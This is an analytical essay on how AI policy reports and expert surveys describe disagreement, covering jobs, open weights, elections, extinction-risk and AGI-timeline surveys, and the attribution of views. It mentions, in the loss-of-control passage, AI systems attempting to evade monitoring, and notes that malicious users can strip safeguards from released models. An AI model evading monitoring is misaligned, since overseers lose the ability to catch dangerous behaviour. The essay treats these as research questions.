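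The section makes clear that the dispute is mostly about whether the condition will hold. According to the section, many of the disagreements come from different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people, and about whether new kinds of work will appear. This is the best answer to the fourth question (why do they differ?) in any of the passages examined here. But the summary omits the condition, which makes a dispute partly about technology look like one about economics. An official who read the summary and wanted to investigate the dispute would probably consult more labour economists, though AI engineers might be more helpful.

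The other answers are weaker. "Economists" is a better-defined group than "experts", but the passage has no numbers for either side. "Modest" and "significantly" don't specify how far apart the views are, since one economist may call a three-point fall in the employment rate modest and another may call it a disaster.

For the fifth question, the section recommends more data on AI adoption, employment and wages. These data would be useful, but employment studies so far, including those from the US and Denmark, can do little to show which camp is right. They measure the effects of AI that does not yet outperform people at nearly all tasks, and both camps can expect those effects to be limited. Evidence on what it costs to have AI do whole jobs, or on how fast new labour-intensive tasks appear, would be more decisive.

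### Openly released model weights

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, study and adapt the model. Nobody can recall it, and malicious users can remove its safeguards. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues discuss one way to judge such a release, by its "marginal risk", which is how much it raises the risk to society above what existing models and other technologies already pose.

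Bengio and colleagues write that marginal risk is hard to estimate and that small increases can add up. They also mention the question of whether open-weight models should face special requirements or receive special exemptions. Different people presumably favour these opposite proposals, but the section does not identify these people or give their arguments, so a reader would have to infer the disagreement from a passage about uncertainty.

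Experts can reach different conclusions about the same releases because they use different baselines. Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the risk of a certain kind of misuse by no more than 5% over its current level. Twenty releases at that limit multiply the risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. An expert who compares the risk just before and just after each release can truthfully say that each one adds very little, while an expert who starts from the risk before the first release can truthfully say that open releases have more than doubled it. Better measurement would not settle which baseline a regulator should use.

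Evidence could help resolve other parts of the dispute. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful capabilities. OpenAI reported that maliciously retrained versions of its gpt-oss models did not reach its high-risk capability thresholds. If results like these held up against determined attackers, some opponents of open release might change their minds.

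Values also matter because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the balance of benefits and risks depends on the decision-maker's risk tolerance. The United Nations report says that open weights let a country keep sensitive data at home and prevent the producer from cutting off access, but that the producer cannot monitor misuse. A government with no domestic AI company may well care more about the first two points than a government that hosts several.

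The wording is probably cautious partly because the safety report does not recommend policies, and listing the opposing views on open weights would come close to listing policy positions. Even so, the report could set out the arguments without endorsing any of them, as it does for jobs.

### Elections

The United Nations report discusses AI and elections in two places. In section 2.7, the panel writes that there are documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by AI-generated deepfakes of candidates, and gives one reference. The panel reports in a separate box on elections that some experts see AI-enabled interference where others dispute it. Someone who reads only section 2.7 will not learn that experts disagree.

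"Heavily influenced" could mean that the deepfakes reached many voters, that they changed many votes, or that they changed the winner. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before it. The labels "some" and "others" don't show which claim an expert disputes. An expert who accepts that a fake video reached a million people but denies that it changed the result would be counted among those who contest the interference, along with colleagues who doubt that the video was AI-generated at all.

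Laboratory evidence doesn't settle the question, because persuading people in an experiment is very different from changing an election. The panel cites research in which additional training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI-generated content can match human-written content at changing beliefs in experiments, but that its real-world use for manipulation, though documented, is not yet widespread. This is compatible with section 2.7, since a few elections could have been badly affected while most were not, but it gives a much less alarming impression.

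For a past election, the answer to the fifth question may be that no evidence would settle the dispute. Ballots are secret, and nobody can rerun the vote without the deepfakes. Records of who saw a video would show its reach, and comparing similar districts with different exposure might give a rough estimate of its effect. But in a very close election, that estimate's margin of error could easily exceed the winner's lead.

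### How readers judge a view from each side

Journalists have a similar problem when they quote one expert on each side of an issue. Critics call this "false balance" when nearly all experts are on one side. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether false balance misleads people even when they can see how many experts hold each view.

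His first experiment, run in three versions with 195, 300 and 301 participants, used film reviews. Participants read about ten unnamed films, five that critics agreed were good and five that divided them. For each film, a table showed how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. One group saw only the table. Another group also saw an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score on a website that combines reviews.

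In all three versions, the group that saw the two excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. The differences were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest came from the third version, in which participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. There, the average estimate for good films was 84.0 with the excerpts and 88.9 without them, while the estimates for mediocre films were almost identical. The effect on accuracy was less reliable, as participants who saw the excerpts made significantly larger errors only in the first version.

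The second experiment, which is closer to the AI documents, used real opinions from a panel of leading US economists. Koehler analysed data from 393 of the 402 participants. Each participant saw one statement and the percentages of the panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On the panel, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules. On whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed that it would and 36% disagreed. Half the conditions also showed a comment from one economist on each side.

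The comments narrowed the difference in perceived agreement between the two kinds of statement, almost entirely because participants perceived less agreement on the statements with a strong consensus. Participants were also less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

For one question, participants had to estimate the chance that two randomly chosen panel members would share an opinion. They could have calculated this chance, which is about 87% for the carbon tax (0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02²) and about 35% for the minimum wage. The comments do not change either figure, but they still reduced the difference between participants' estimates for the two kinds of statement.

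So stating the numbers did not fully correct the impression. The experiments do not show how much the numbers helped, because every participant saw them. Koehler cites earlier research in which information about the balance of opinion reduced the effect of false balance. He also cites Kortenkamp and Basten (2015), whose results suggest that a vague label, such as calling an expert "one of the few who disagrees", is only a partial remedy. A sentence with "some" and "others" contains even less information than that label.

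Psychologists at Northwestern University later studied false balance on climate change, a kind of scientific subject that Koehler's experiments had not covered. *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022) reports that they found it can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus. *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, published by the university, reports that a statement emphasising the experts' broad consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. This doesn't contradict Koehler, since a statement can reduce a distortion without removing it.

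The order of the comments may also matter. Koehler's participants thought there was more basis for government policy when the supporting economist came first (3.25 against 2.87 on a five-point scale). Order had no significant effect on his measures of perceived agreement, so this difference could be due to chance. An order effect would still be easy to guard against. The 2026 safety report puts the sceptics about loss of control first in its list of key points and second in its main text.

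None of this research tested officials or used documents about AI. Koehler paid his participants 25 cents for about five minutes' work, and an official with a decision to make may read more carefully. A quotation from an individual is also more vivid than the words "some experts". The wording of the AI documents could therefore have a smaller effect, or none.

The most useful result for these documents is that the distortion was concentrated on issues with a strong consensus. A sentence that gives each side a clause does little harm when experts really are divided, as may well be the case for loss of control, on which expert opinion varies greatly. The same sentence could seriously mislead if 95% of specialists hold one view, and readers cannot tell from the wording which case applies.

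### When no head count exists

The best defence of "some experts" is that it is true and authors often have nothing more precise to report. Surveys show how many experts hold a given view on certain questions, but on many others nobody has asked a suitable sample. Writing "most" or "about a third" without a survey would mean inventing a finding, and people would probably go on citing the figure without its caveats.

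Counting references does not show how experts are divided. In the main text on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that extreme outcomes are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible, but they chose which works to cite, and one expert can write several of them. People who think a scenario is far-fetched also have less reason to write papers about it.

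This defence is sound about numbers, but it covers only the second of the five questions. Without a survey, authors can still explain why experts differ, as the passage on jobs does, and say what evidence would change the experts' minds. They can also say that no survey exists. A reader who sees "some experts" cannot tell whether the authors looked for a count and found none, had one and left it out, or never looked. If the authors say they found none, a research funder can decide whether to pay for a survey.

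Authors sometimes know that a view has very few defenders, even though nobody has counted them. "Some" would then overstate their number, and "a few", with a reason given, would be better. Authors who hold the majority view may underestimate the minority, so they should let someone who holds the minority view check the wording.

For loss of control, a fuller passage might read: "We know of no representative survey on this question. Some experts think these scenarios are implausible because they expect AI never to have the necessary capabilities, and others because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts who take the risk seriously doubt one or both of these claims. Tests of what AI systems can do are relevant to the first claim, and the systems' attempts to evade monitoring are relevant to the second." Apart from the first and last sentences, nearly all of this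 is already in the 2026 edition or follows from it.

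## Ranges and surveys of expert views

How much readers can learn about disagreement from a range depends on what its two numbers stand for, even though they look more precise than the words "some" and "others". Writers use the word "range" for at least four different things.

### Four kinds of range

Suppose that five economists forecast a country's annual growth. Their best estimates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each also gives an interval that extends one percentage point on either side of her best estimate, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure will fall inside it. A report could call any of these "the range":

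- the lowest and highest expert estimates, 1–5%;
- the middle half of the experts, or interquartile range, 2–4%;
- a typical expert's own uncertainty interval, which for the economist in the middle is also 2–4%;
- the spread of published studies, which would be 4–5% if only the two most optimistic economists had published anything.

The middle half and the typical expert's own interval both happen to be 2–4% here, but the middle half shows how much the experts disagree, while the interval shows how uncertain a typical expert is. If all five economists changed their best estimate of growth to 3% without becoming more certain, the middle half would shrink to 3% and the typical expert's own interval would still be 2–4%.

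The lowest and highest estimates depend on only two people, which is why the evenly split panel A and the nearly unanimous panel B in the earlier example both had a range of 5–45%. This kind of range can also only widen as more people answer, so a survey of 1,500 experts will usually have a wider one than a panel of 20, even if the two groups disagree equally. The middle half doesn't have this problem, but it can leave out a minority of up to a quarter at either end, however extreme their views. The spread of published studies is the least reliable guide to what experts believe, because one economist may have published five estimates and another none, and an estimate may rest on an assumption that its author considers unlikely.

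A report can also combine the experts' own intervals in two ways. It can take the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends, which gives 2–4% in the example. Or it can average the five probability distributions and read the interval off the result, which gives about 0.9–5.1% if each economist's uncertainty follows a bell curve. The second interval is wider because it includes the disagreement between the economists as well as the uncertainty of each.

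Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published two kinds of range for a survey on the US economy. Economists forecast average growth in gross domestic product (GDP) for 2025–2029, assuming rapid AI progress. The medians of their lower and upper ends were 1.2% and 5.5%, while the average of their distributions ran from 1.2% to 6.4%. Karger and colleagues use the medians for their main results and cite research suggesting that this method may give more accurate forecasts. The medians may still be a poor record of how much the economists disagree, so a reader interested in disagreement also needs the averaged distribution.

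### The UN panel on AI and economic growth

In section 3.3 of its Preliminary Report, the United Nations panel writes that macroeconomic forecasts about AI "span an order of magnitude". Conservative estimates are that AI will add under 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Intermediate estimates are that GDP will be 5–7% higher over the same period. In a scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel uses the median from the survey by Karger and colleagues as a reference point for these figures.

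The panel's notes trace the conservative estimate to the economist Daron Acemoglu, the 7% to the bank Goldman Sachs, and the tenfold increase to the economists Korinek and Suh. They do not give a separate source for the 5%. The figures measure different things:

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | At most 0.71% | Total gain in TFP over ten years | Calculation that assumes what he considers realistic adoption |
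| Goldman Sachs | 7% | Total gain in global GDP over ten years | The bank's projection |
| Korinek and Suh | Roughly tenfold | Output, with no date in the paragraph | Scenario of full automation |
| Karger and colleagues | 1.2% | Annual US TFP growth to 2030, from all causes | Median of economists' forecasts |

The phrase "an order of magnitude" fits the first two rows, since 7% is about ten times 0.71%, although one figure is a gain in GDP and the other a gain in productivity. It does not fit the third row, where a tenfold rise is an increase of 900%, more than a thousand times Acemoglu's figure.

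The first and third rows also don't show that anyone disagrees. Acemoglu could be right about the next ten years while Korinek and Suh are right about what would happen if machines did everything. Karger and colleagues similarly observe that Acemoglu and the more optimistic Trammell and Korinek agree on the theoretical mechanisms but apply them to very different scenarios. For the paragraph to record disagreement, the panel would have to add how likely each of these economists thinks full automation is, and by when.

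The error in the last row matters more. The panel describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to TFP, but Karger and colleagues asked for overall TFP growth, which would not be zero without AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in a blog post about the survey, gives 1% as the baseline for 2025. If growth had otherwise stayed at that level, AI's contribution in the median forecast would be about 0.2 percentage points a year, or 2% over ten years. Attributing the full 1.2% a year to AI gives nearly 13% over the same period, well above the "intermediate" estimates. The correct reading puts the median forecast much closer to Acemoglu's. The subtraction is crude, because some economists may have expected growth to change for reasons unrelated to AI, but it is much less misleading than attributing all productivity growth to AI.

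The Goldman Sachs figures also need an explanation. According to the panel's footnote, the bank projects a 7% increase in global GDP and a rise of 1.5 percentage points in annual productivity growth over a decade. The second figure would compound to about 16%, so the two presumably refer to different places or periods, but the footnote doesn't specify which.

The paper by Karger and colleagues, which the panel cites, gives figures in a common unit. Its literature review puts Acemoglu's estimate at about 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year, one by Filippucci, Gal and Schief at 0.25–0.6, and one by Aghion and Bunel at 0.5–1.3. The highest is nearly 19 times the lowest, so the panel could have supported its statement about an order of magnitude with comparable numbers. That range would still only describe the spread across studies, without showing how many economists hold each view.

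The survey is the only source in the paragraph that put the same question to a group of experts, but the panel reports only the survey's medians. The paragraph therefore doesn't show whether the economists' answers clustered around 1.2% or varied widely. The panel does mention in a footnote that most of the disagreement lies within the survey's scenarios for AI progress rather than between them. This is useful, but an official who reads only the main text will miss it.

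### The IPCC's sea-level range of 2007

The UN panel's range is too wide to describe a disagreement because it combines different quantities. A range can also be too narrow because it leaves out the part that was hardest to estimate.

In its Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. *Sea level rise projections for current generation CGCMs* (2008) specifies that these figures compare the last decade of the 21st century with the last two decades of the 20th. Most of the projected rise came from processes that climate models could represent, such as the expansion of warming water and the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions. The models could not properly represent rapid changes in the flow of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets.

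The IPCC's range included a constant contribution from this ice flow but omitted the possibility that the flow would accelerate. RealClimate (2007), a blog on climate science, explains that observations suggested a contribution of 0 to 0.7 mm a year between 1993 and 2003, and that the projections held this constant until 2100, which adds at most 7 cm over a century. RealClimate gives the best estimates for the warmest scenario, which determined the top of the range: 28 cm from thermal expansion, 12 cm from glaciers and −3 cm from the balance of snowfall and melting on the ice sheets, a total of 37 cm before the constant term for ice flow.

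Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the search for agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. In passages reproduced in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they point out that the IPCC's new range for sea-level rise had a lower upper bound than its previous one, although recent observations had just shown how poor the ice-sheet models were. The previous summary for policymakers had also given a numerical estimate of what West Antarctica might contribute after 2100. The new summary did not mention West Antarctica, even though its ice could raise sea levels by about five metres. Oppenheimer and colleagues presume that the omission reflects a lack of consensus.

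The IPCC's summary acknowledged that the ice sheets might contribute more to sea-level rise, but it gave this warning separately from the range, and numbers are easier to repeat than caveats. In IEEE Spectrum's interview *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, a climate scientist complains that the writer Bjørn Lomborg used the published range to present sea-level rise as "no big deal".

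In January 2008, a reply titled *A closer look at the IPCC report* called several of these criticisms misleading, including the claim that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. If nobody can model a process, describing it in words is more honest than inventing an upper bound, which would give readers false confidence. The omission is therefore defensible, and may reflect shared ignorance rather than disagreement among experts.

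Even so, the IPCC had other options. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggest estimates based on past observations for the 21st century, and expert elicitation for the longer term. The IPCC could also have put the warning in the same line as the numbers, for example "18 to 59 cm, plus an unknown amount from faster ice flow". A year later, scientists led by Pfeffer estimated the physical limits on how quickly the ice could drain. According to RealClimate (2008), which described the calculations as back-of-the-envelope, Pfeffer's team arrived at a total rise of 80 cm to 2 m by 2100. That whole range is above the IPCC's. The difference shows how much the total depended on the faster ice flow that the IPCC left out, though it doesn't prove that the IPCC's figures were wrong.

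### What two recent surveys found

A survey can show how many experts hold each view if it publishes the distribution of answers and not just an average. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

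In one question, respondents estimated how likely it is that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high estimates. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

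These two shares are more informative than either average. About half of the respondents put the risk below 10%, about a quarter between 10% and 25%, and about a quarter at 25% or higher. Respondents were split almost evenly on whether the risk reaches 10%, so neither view is fringe. The near-even split also means that a few answers could shift the median. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and if a few respondents in a hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. The rise since 2023 may therefore reflect a smaller change in opinion than a doubling suggests.

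The answers do not show what the respondents were worried about. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and permanent disempowerment at 19% gives the same answer as someone who reverses the two figures. The question is also broader than the disputes over loss of control described earlier, since people could cause either outcome with AI that remains under somebody's control.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers about AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by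 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The years 2039 and 2065 mark a typical expert's own uncertainty interval, so "25% by 2039" does not mean that a quarter of the experts expect AGI by then. The three published dates might be the same whether the experts all gave nearly identical answers or their median years ranged from 2028 to 2095.

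The 2050 estimate is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Her overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, around 2057 if the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. An official who remembers only that "the median expert expects AGI by 2050" would be about seven years too early.

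The institute did publish a head count for another question in the same wave. Panelists rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Among experts who had also answered nine months earlier, the share who considered "technology of the century", a level comparable to electricity, the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Because the same people answered both times, a change in membership can't explain the shift.

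The beliefs recorded in a survey may be out of date by the time it is published. The median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. The AI Impacts answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

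### How wording changes the answer

The same AI Impacts survey included two versions of the question of when machines will be able to do all human work. The year by which researchers gave a 50% chance was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how machines could do every task better and more cheaply while some occupation remained impossible to automate for another 56 years. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think that definitions and the form of the question contribute. The 2023 round also had a large gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports corresponding years of 2047 and 2116 for that round, which 2,778 researchers answered. The date for tasks moved by five years between the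 rounds, a small change compared with the effect of the wording.

Questions about tasks may lead respondents to picture what a machine can do in a laboratory, while questions about occupations may bring to mind judges, priests and nurses, whom people may not want to replace. If so, some of the difference in answers reflects views about adoption and values rather than technology. A funder could test this by randomly assigning half of the respondents to explain their answers and the other half to read both definitions before answering.

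Definitions also differ between surveys. The table compares four questions that a newspaper might summarise as "when will AI match humans?":

| Survey | What AI must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (tasks) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts (occupations) | Automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 50% chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
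| Cybernews | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at least as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% of respondents say it already exists |

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews poll that had only 103 respondents and should carry little weight. The poll still illustrates how a loose definition of AGI can lead respondents to disagree about whether it exists now, while the institute asked its panel for a date decades ahead.

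In one comparison in the table, the stricter definition has the earlier date, 2042 rather than 2050. An AI system that did every task better and more cheaply than people would easily satisfy the institute's criteria, which exclude physical work and allow higher costs, so a single group of consistent forecasters could not expect the harder achievement first. The difference may be partly because the institute asked when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will dispute it until 2045 should answer 2045. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the choice of respondents and the form of the question.

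Questions about what a panel will say can also confuse the people who report the results. In an earlier wave, the average answer to a question about "rapid" AI progress by 2030 was 23%. After critics objected to presenting this figure as a plain probability, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* and the accompanying report changed the wording to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the state of AI is closest to the rapid scenario. The average would be 23% if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would say so, which would make the chance of a majority zero, but also if every expert saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would say so, which would make the chance of a majority 23%.

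The word "catastrophe" causes the same difficulty in studies of AI risk. MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The MIT definition of such harm includes any loss of more than $100 billion, which a large cyberattack could cause without threatening human survival. Without that definition, the result sounds far more alarming than the AI Impacts median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, which had no such deadline. An official who quoted both results without the definitions would make the experts appear to disagree sharply when they may not.

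### Who answers

A survey covers only the people who reply, but an official usually wants to know about a larger group. In the AI Impacts survey, nine in ten of those invited did not reply. If 51% of respondents put the risk of the worst outcomes at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere between about 5% and 95%. The extremes are implausible, but modest differences in willingness to reply also affect the result. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, their share of everyone invited would be about 34%, not 51%.

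A check for nonresponse bias in the 2023 round of the survey found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits that could be observed without a reply, but less so about opinions, which were known only for people who replied.

Karger and colleagues had an even lower response rate of 3%, with 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted completing the survey. After checking eligibility, they used answers from 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals. The economists in the sample were younger and more often based in Europe than those invited, and had fewer publications in leading journals. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups, which changed the results very little. The weighting adjusts for experience and region, but it would not correct the results if economists who find AI exciting were more willing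 to spend a day on the questions.

The team accepted a small sample to get more careful answers. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, and the team asked participants to revise forecasts that contradicted each other. A similar consistency check might have caught the discrepancy between the AI Impacts answers about tasks and occupations, at least among respondents who had seen both questions.

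Survey results also depend on who is invited. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the companies building the most advanced AI. A sample of 25 can't establish how large that difference is, but the finding is relevant to the AI Impacts survey. The researchers who ran that survey think it under-represents those companies, because their staff now publish less at the venues from which it drew its names. If company researchers in general expect faster progress, a sample with more of them would have given a date earlier than 2042. That date would not necessarily be more accurate. Company staff see unreleased systems, but their careers and shares depend on rapid progress, and people who expect little from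 AI are less likely to join such companies.

Karger and colleagues found that differences between their groups were small compared with disagreement within each group, which suggests that survey results don't depend mostly on who is invited, at least for economic forecasts. For example, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of slow AI progress by 2030 between 16.5% and 60%. The average superforecaster said 45% and the average economist 38.6%, a gap of only about six points. A report that contrasts "economists" with "AI experts" may therefore leave out most of the disagreement.

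Some procedures also change the views they record. The MIT study used a three-round Delphi process, in which experts answer anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and then revise their answers. Anonymity limits the pressure to conform, and experts should change their minds when they learn of a good argument. Still, a narrower spread in the last round could mean that the experts learned from each other or that some drifted towards the middle. Publishing the spread for every round, with the reasons for large revisions, would help readers distinguish between the two.

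### Displays that keep individuals visible

If a panel is small enough, its report can show every member's answer. One method is to show a separate probability distribution for each expert. Climate researchers have worked with distributions elicited from experts for decades, in studies such as *Subjective judgements by climate experts* (Morgan and Keith, 1995). A typical chart has one row per expert, with a bar for the interval the expert considers likely and a mark for the best estimate.

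Such a chart lets readers distinguish disagreement from uncertainty. If two experts' best estimates are 2% and 4% and both have intervals of 0–8%, each regards the other's estimate as quite possible. If their intervals are 1.5–2.5% and 3.5–4.5%, each thinks the other is almost certainly wrong. The best estimates are equally far apart in both cases, but the disagreement is much deeper in the second. A report that gave only the lowest and highest estimates, or only the middle half, would not show this difference.

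Interviews can also reveal what experts would need to learn. Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face. All of them named cloud feedbacks as the largest contributor to their uncertainty about future temperatures. This gives a research funder an answer to the fifth question, what evidence would settle the matter, which a chart of temperatures alone could not. Nobody can say whether AI experts would agree on the largest contributor to their own uncertainty until someone asks them.

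Expert elicitation has critics, and even Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, treats it as an addition to other evidence that is sensible only in some circumstances. Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists uncertainty*, question the assumption that probabilities can express what an expert knows. An AI researcher with no stable view on the probability of human disempowerment may still enter a number because the form has a field for one. Her answer then looks as reliable on the chart as that of a colleague who has studied the question for years. Letting experts decline a question, and reporting how many did, would reduce this problem.

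The US Federal Reserve uses a simpler display called the dot plot. Four times a year, it publishes a chart with dots showing the interest rate each policymaker considers appropriate for the end of each of the next few years. Readers can see whether the dots form one cluster or two, and whether an extreme view has one supporter or six. The dots are anonymous, which protects the policymakers but prevents readers from following one person's view from year to year. They also don't show how uncertain each policymaker is, and they mix forecasts with preferences, because the appropriate rate depends on how much unemployment a policymaker would accept to lower inflation.

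A dot plot would suit the UN panel, which has only 40 members. On a question such as AI's contribution to annual productivity growth by 2030, each member would give one number, and the chart would take up half a page of the report. Many members are not economists, so the panel would have to label the chart as a record of its members' own views. Anonymity would also be imperfect. The group is small and its members have published widely, so colleagues could probably guess who had placed the dot farthest from the rest.

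## Positions attributed to people, groups or papers

An anonymous chart shows how a group's answers are spread, but not who gave each one. A document can show where a view comes from by attributing it to a paper, group or person. How useful this is depends on which of these the document names and whether it also gives the reasons for the view.

### From a reference number to a name

The least informative attributions credit a view to an unnamed group and add only a reference number. In a box on open-source AI, the United Nations panel writes that researchers "consistently advocate" rigorous tests of a model's safety before publication, but it cites only one work, which can't show what researchers in general advocate.

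Numbered citations also make it hard to notice when several claims share a source. The panel lists the 2026 International AI Safety Report twice, as references 10 and 21, so a reader counting references would count it twice. The panel cites it for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that current governance instruments are insufficient, among other things. Citing the report is reasonable because it reviews a large literature, but it shares several contributors with the panel, and readers could take that into account if the sentences citing the report named it.

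If the text names a study, readers can check its date, method and funding. The panel's footnote on the Goldman Sachs growth forecast names Briggs and Kodnani as the authors. The executive summary, however, cites only "one study" for the finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even a named study may not show what its authors believe, as with Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation.

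Attributing a view to a named group, such as economists or AI developers, gives readers some idea of what the people who hold it know and stand to gain. An official will want to know, for example, if everyone who considers a safeguard adequate works for the company that sells it. The label can also mislead, because most of the disagreement may be within groups, as Karger and colleagues found for economic forecasts.

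A named person can correct a misreport or answer an objection. At the launch of the panel's report, according to the UN's automatic transcript, Bengio said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, and added, "There is no evidence for that." If he had named one of them, reporters could have asked that person for evidence. But the people named tend to hold extreme views. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) introduces his survey with the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. These two figures don't show where other experts stand.

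### Why expert bodies withhold names

At the same press conference, a reporter asked Bengio which institution was doing good work on the economics of AI. He said that some were, but that he would not "select organizations and people". Presumably he didn't want to seem to endorse anyone, which is not usually why expert bodies keep their members' positions anonymous.

One reason for not attributing positions to members is that published minutes could inhibit free discussion. This is a good argument for private meetings, but it doesn't apply to the positions members hold at the end. A member could argue in private for three months and then sign a one-sentence statement of her final position.

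Members may also fear their employers. A researcher at an AI company or a state university could lose a promotion over a published view, even when serving "in a personal capacity", because the employer can still read the report. However, anonymity also protects members who defer to their employers, and readers have good reason to want to know about them. A partial solution is to publish members' sectors instead of their names, for example "four of the six members who work for companies reject this finding". Like a dot plot, this only imperfectly protects anonymity on a small panel.

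The third concern is lobbying. Someone who knows that a finding has a majority of one, and which members are undecided, knows whom to lobby. This is a strong reason to keep positions secret while the text can still change, but a much weaker one after publication. The names of the UN panel's 40 members are public anyway, and a member who has given reasons in print will find it harder to reverse her position without an explanation.

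A body could keep its drafts and debates private and publish names only with the final text. If signing were voluntary, though, people with secure jobs would sign more often, so the named views would be a biased sample of the members' views.

### Signed statements by the chairs

Chairs already publish views under their own names, as Bengio did in his note on OpenAI's o3 model in the January 2025 safety report. The test results came out after the text was finished, too late for the 96 contributors to review a new passage, so Bengio alone took responsibility for it. The note reports the results and his reaction to them but doesn't record a dispute, and readers can't infer from it whether the other contributors found the results as significant as he did.

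The message that Bengio and Maria Ressa released with the UN panel's report on 1 July 2026 is more opinionated than the report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists it on the web page for its *Preliminary Report* as a separate document under their two names, and the United Nations press release calls it a "personal message". Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes the co-chairs as writing that the race for advantage is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", and that AI "is becoming a weapon and a tool of domination". On the same subject, the panel's executive summary warns that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture".

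The difference between "could" and "is becoming" shows that two members hold a stronger view than the shared text expresses. Readers cannot tell whether the other 38 rejected the stronger wording, agreed with it but thought the evidence too thin, or never saw it.

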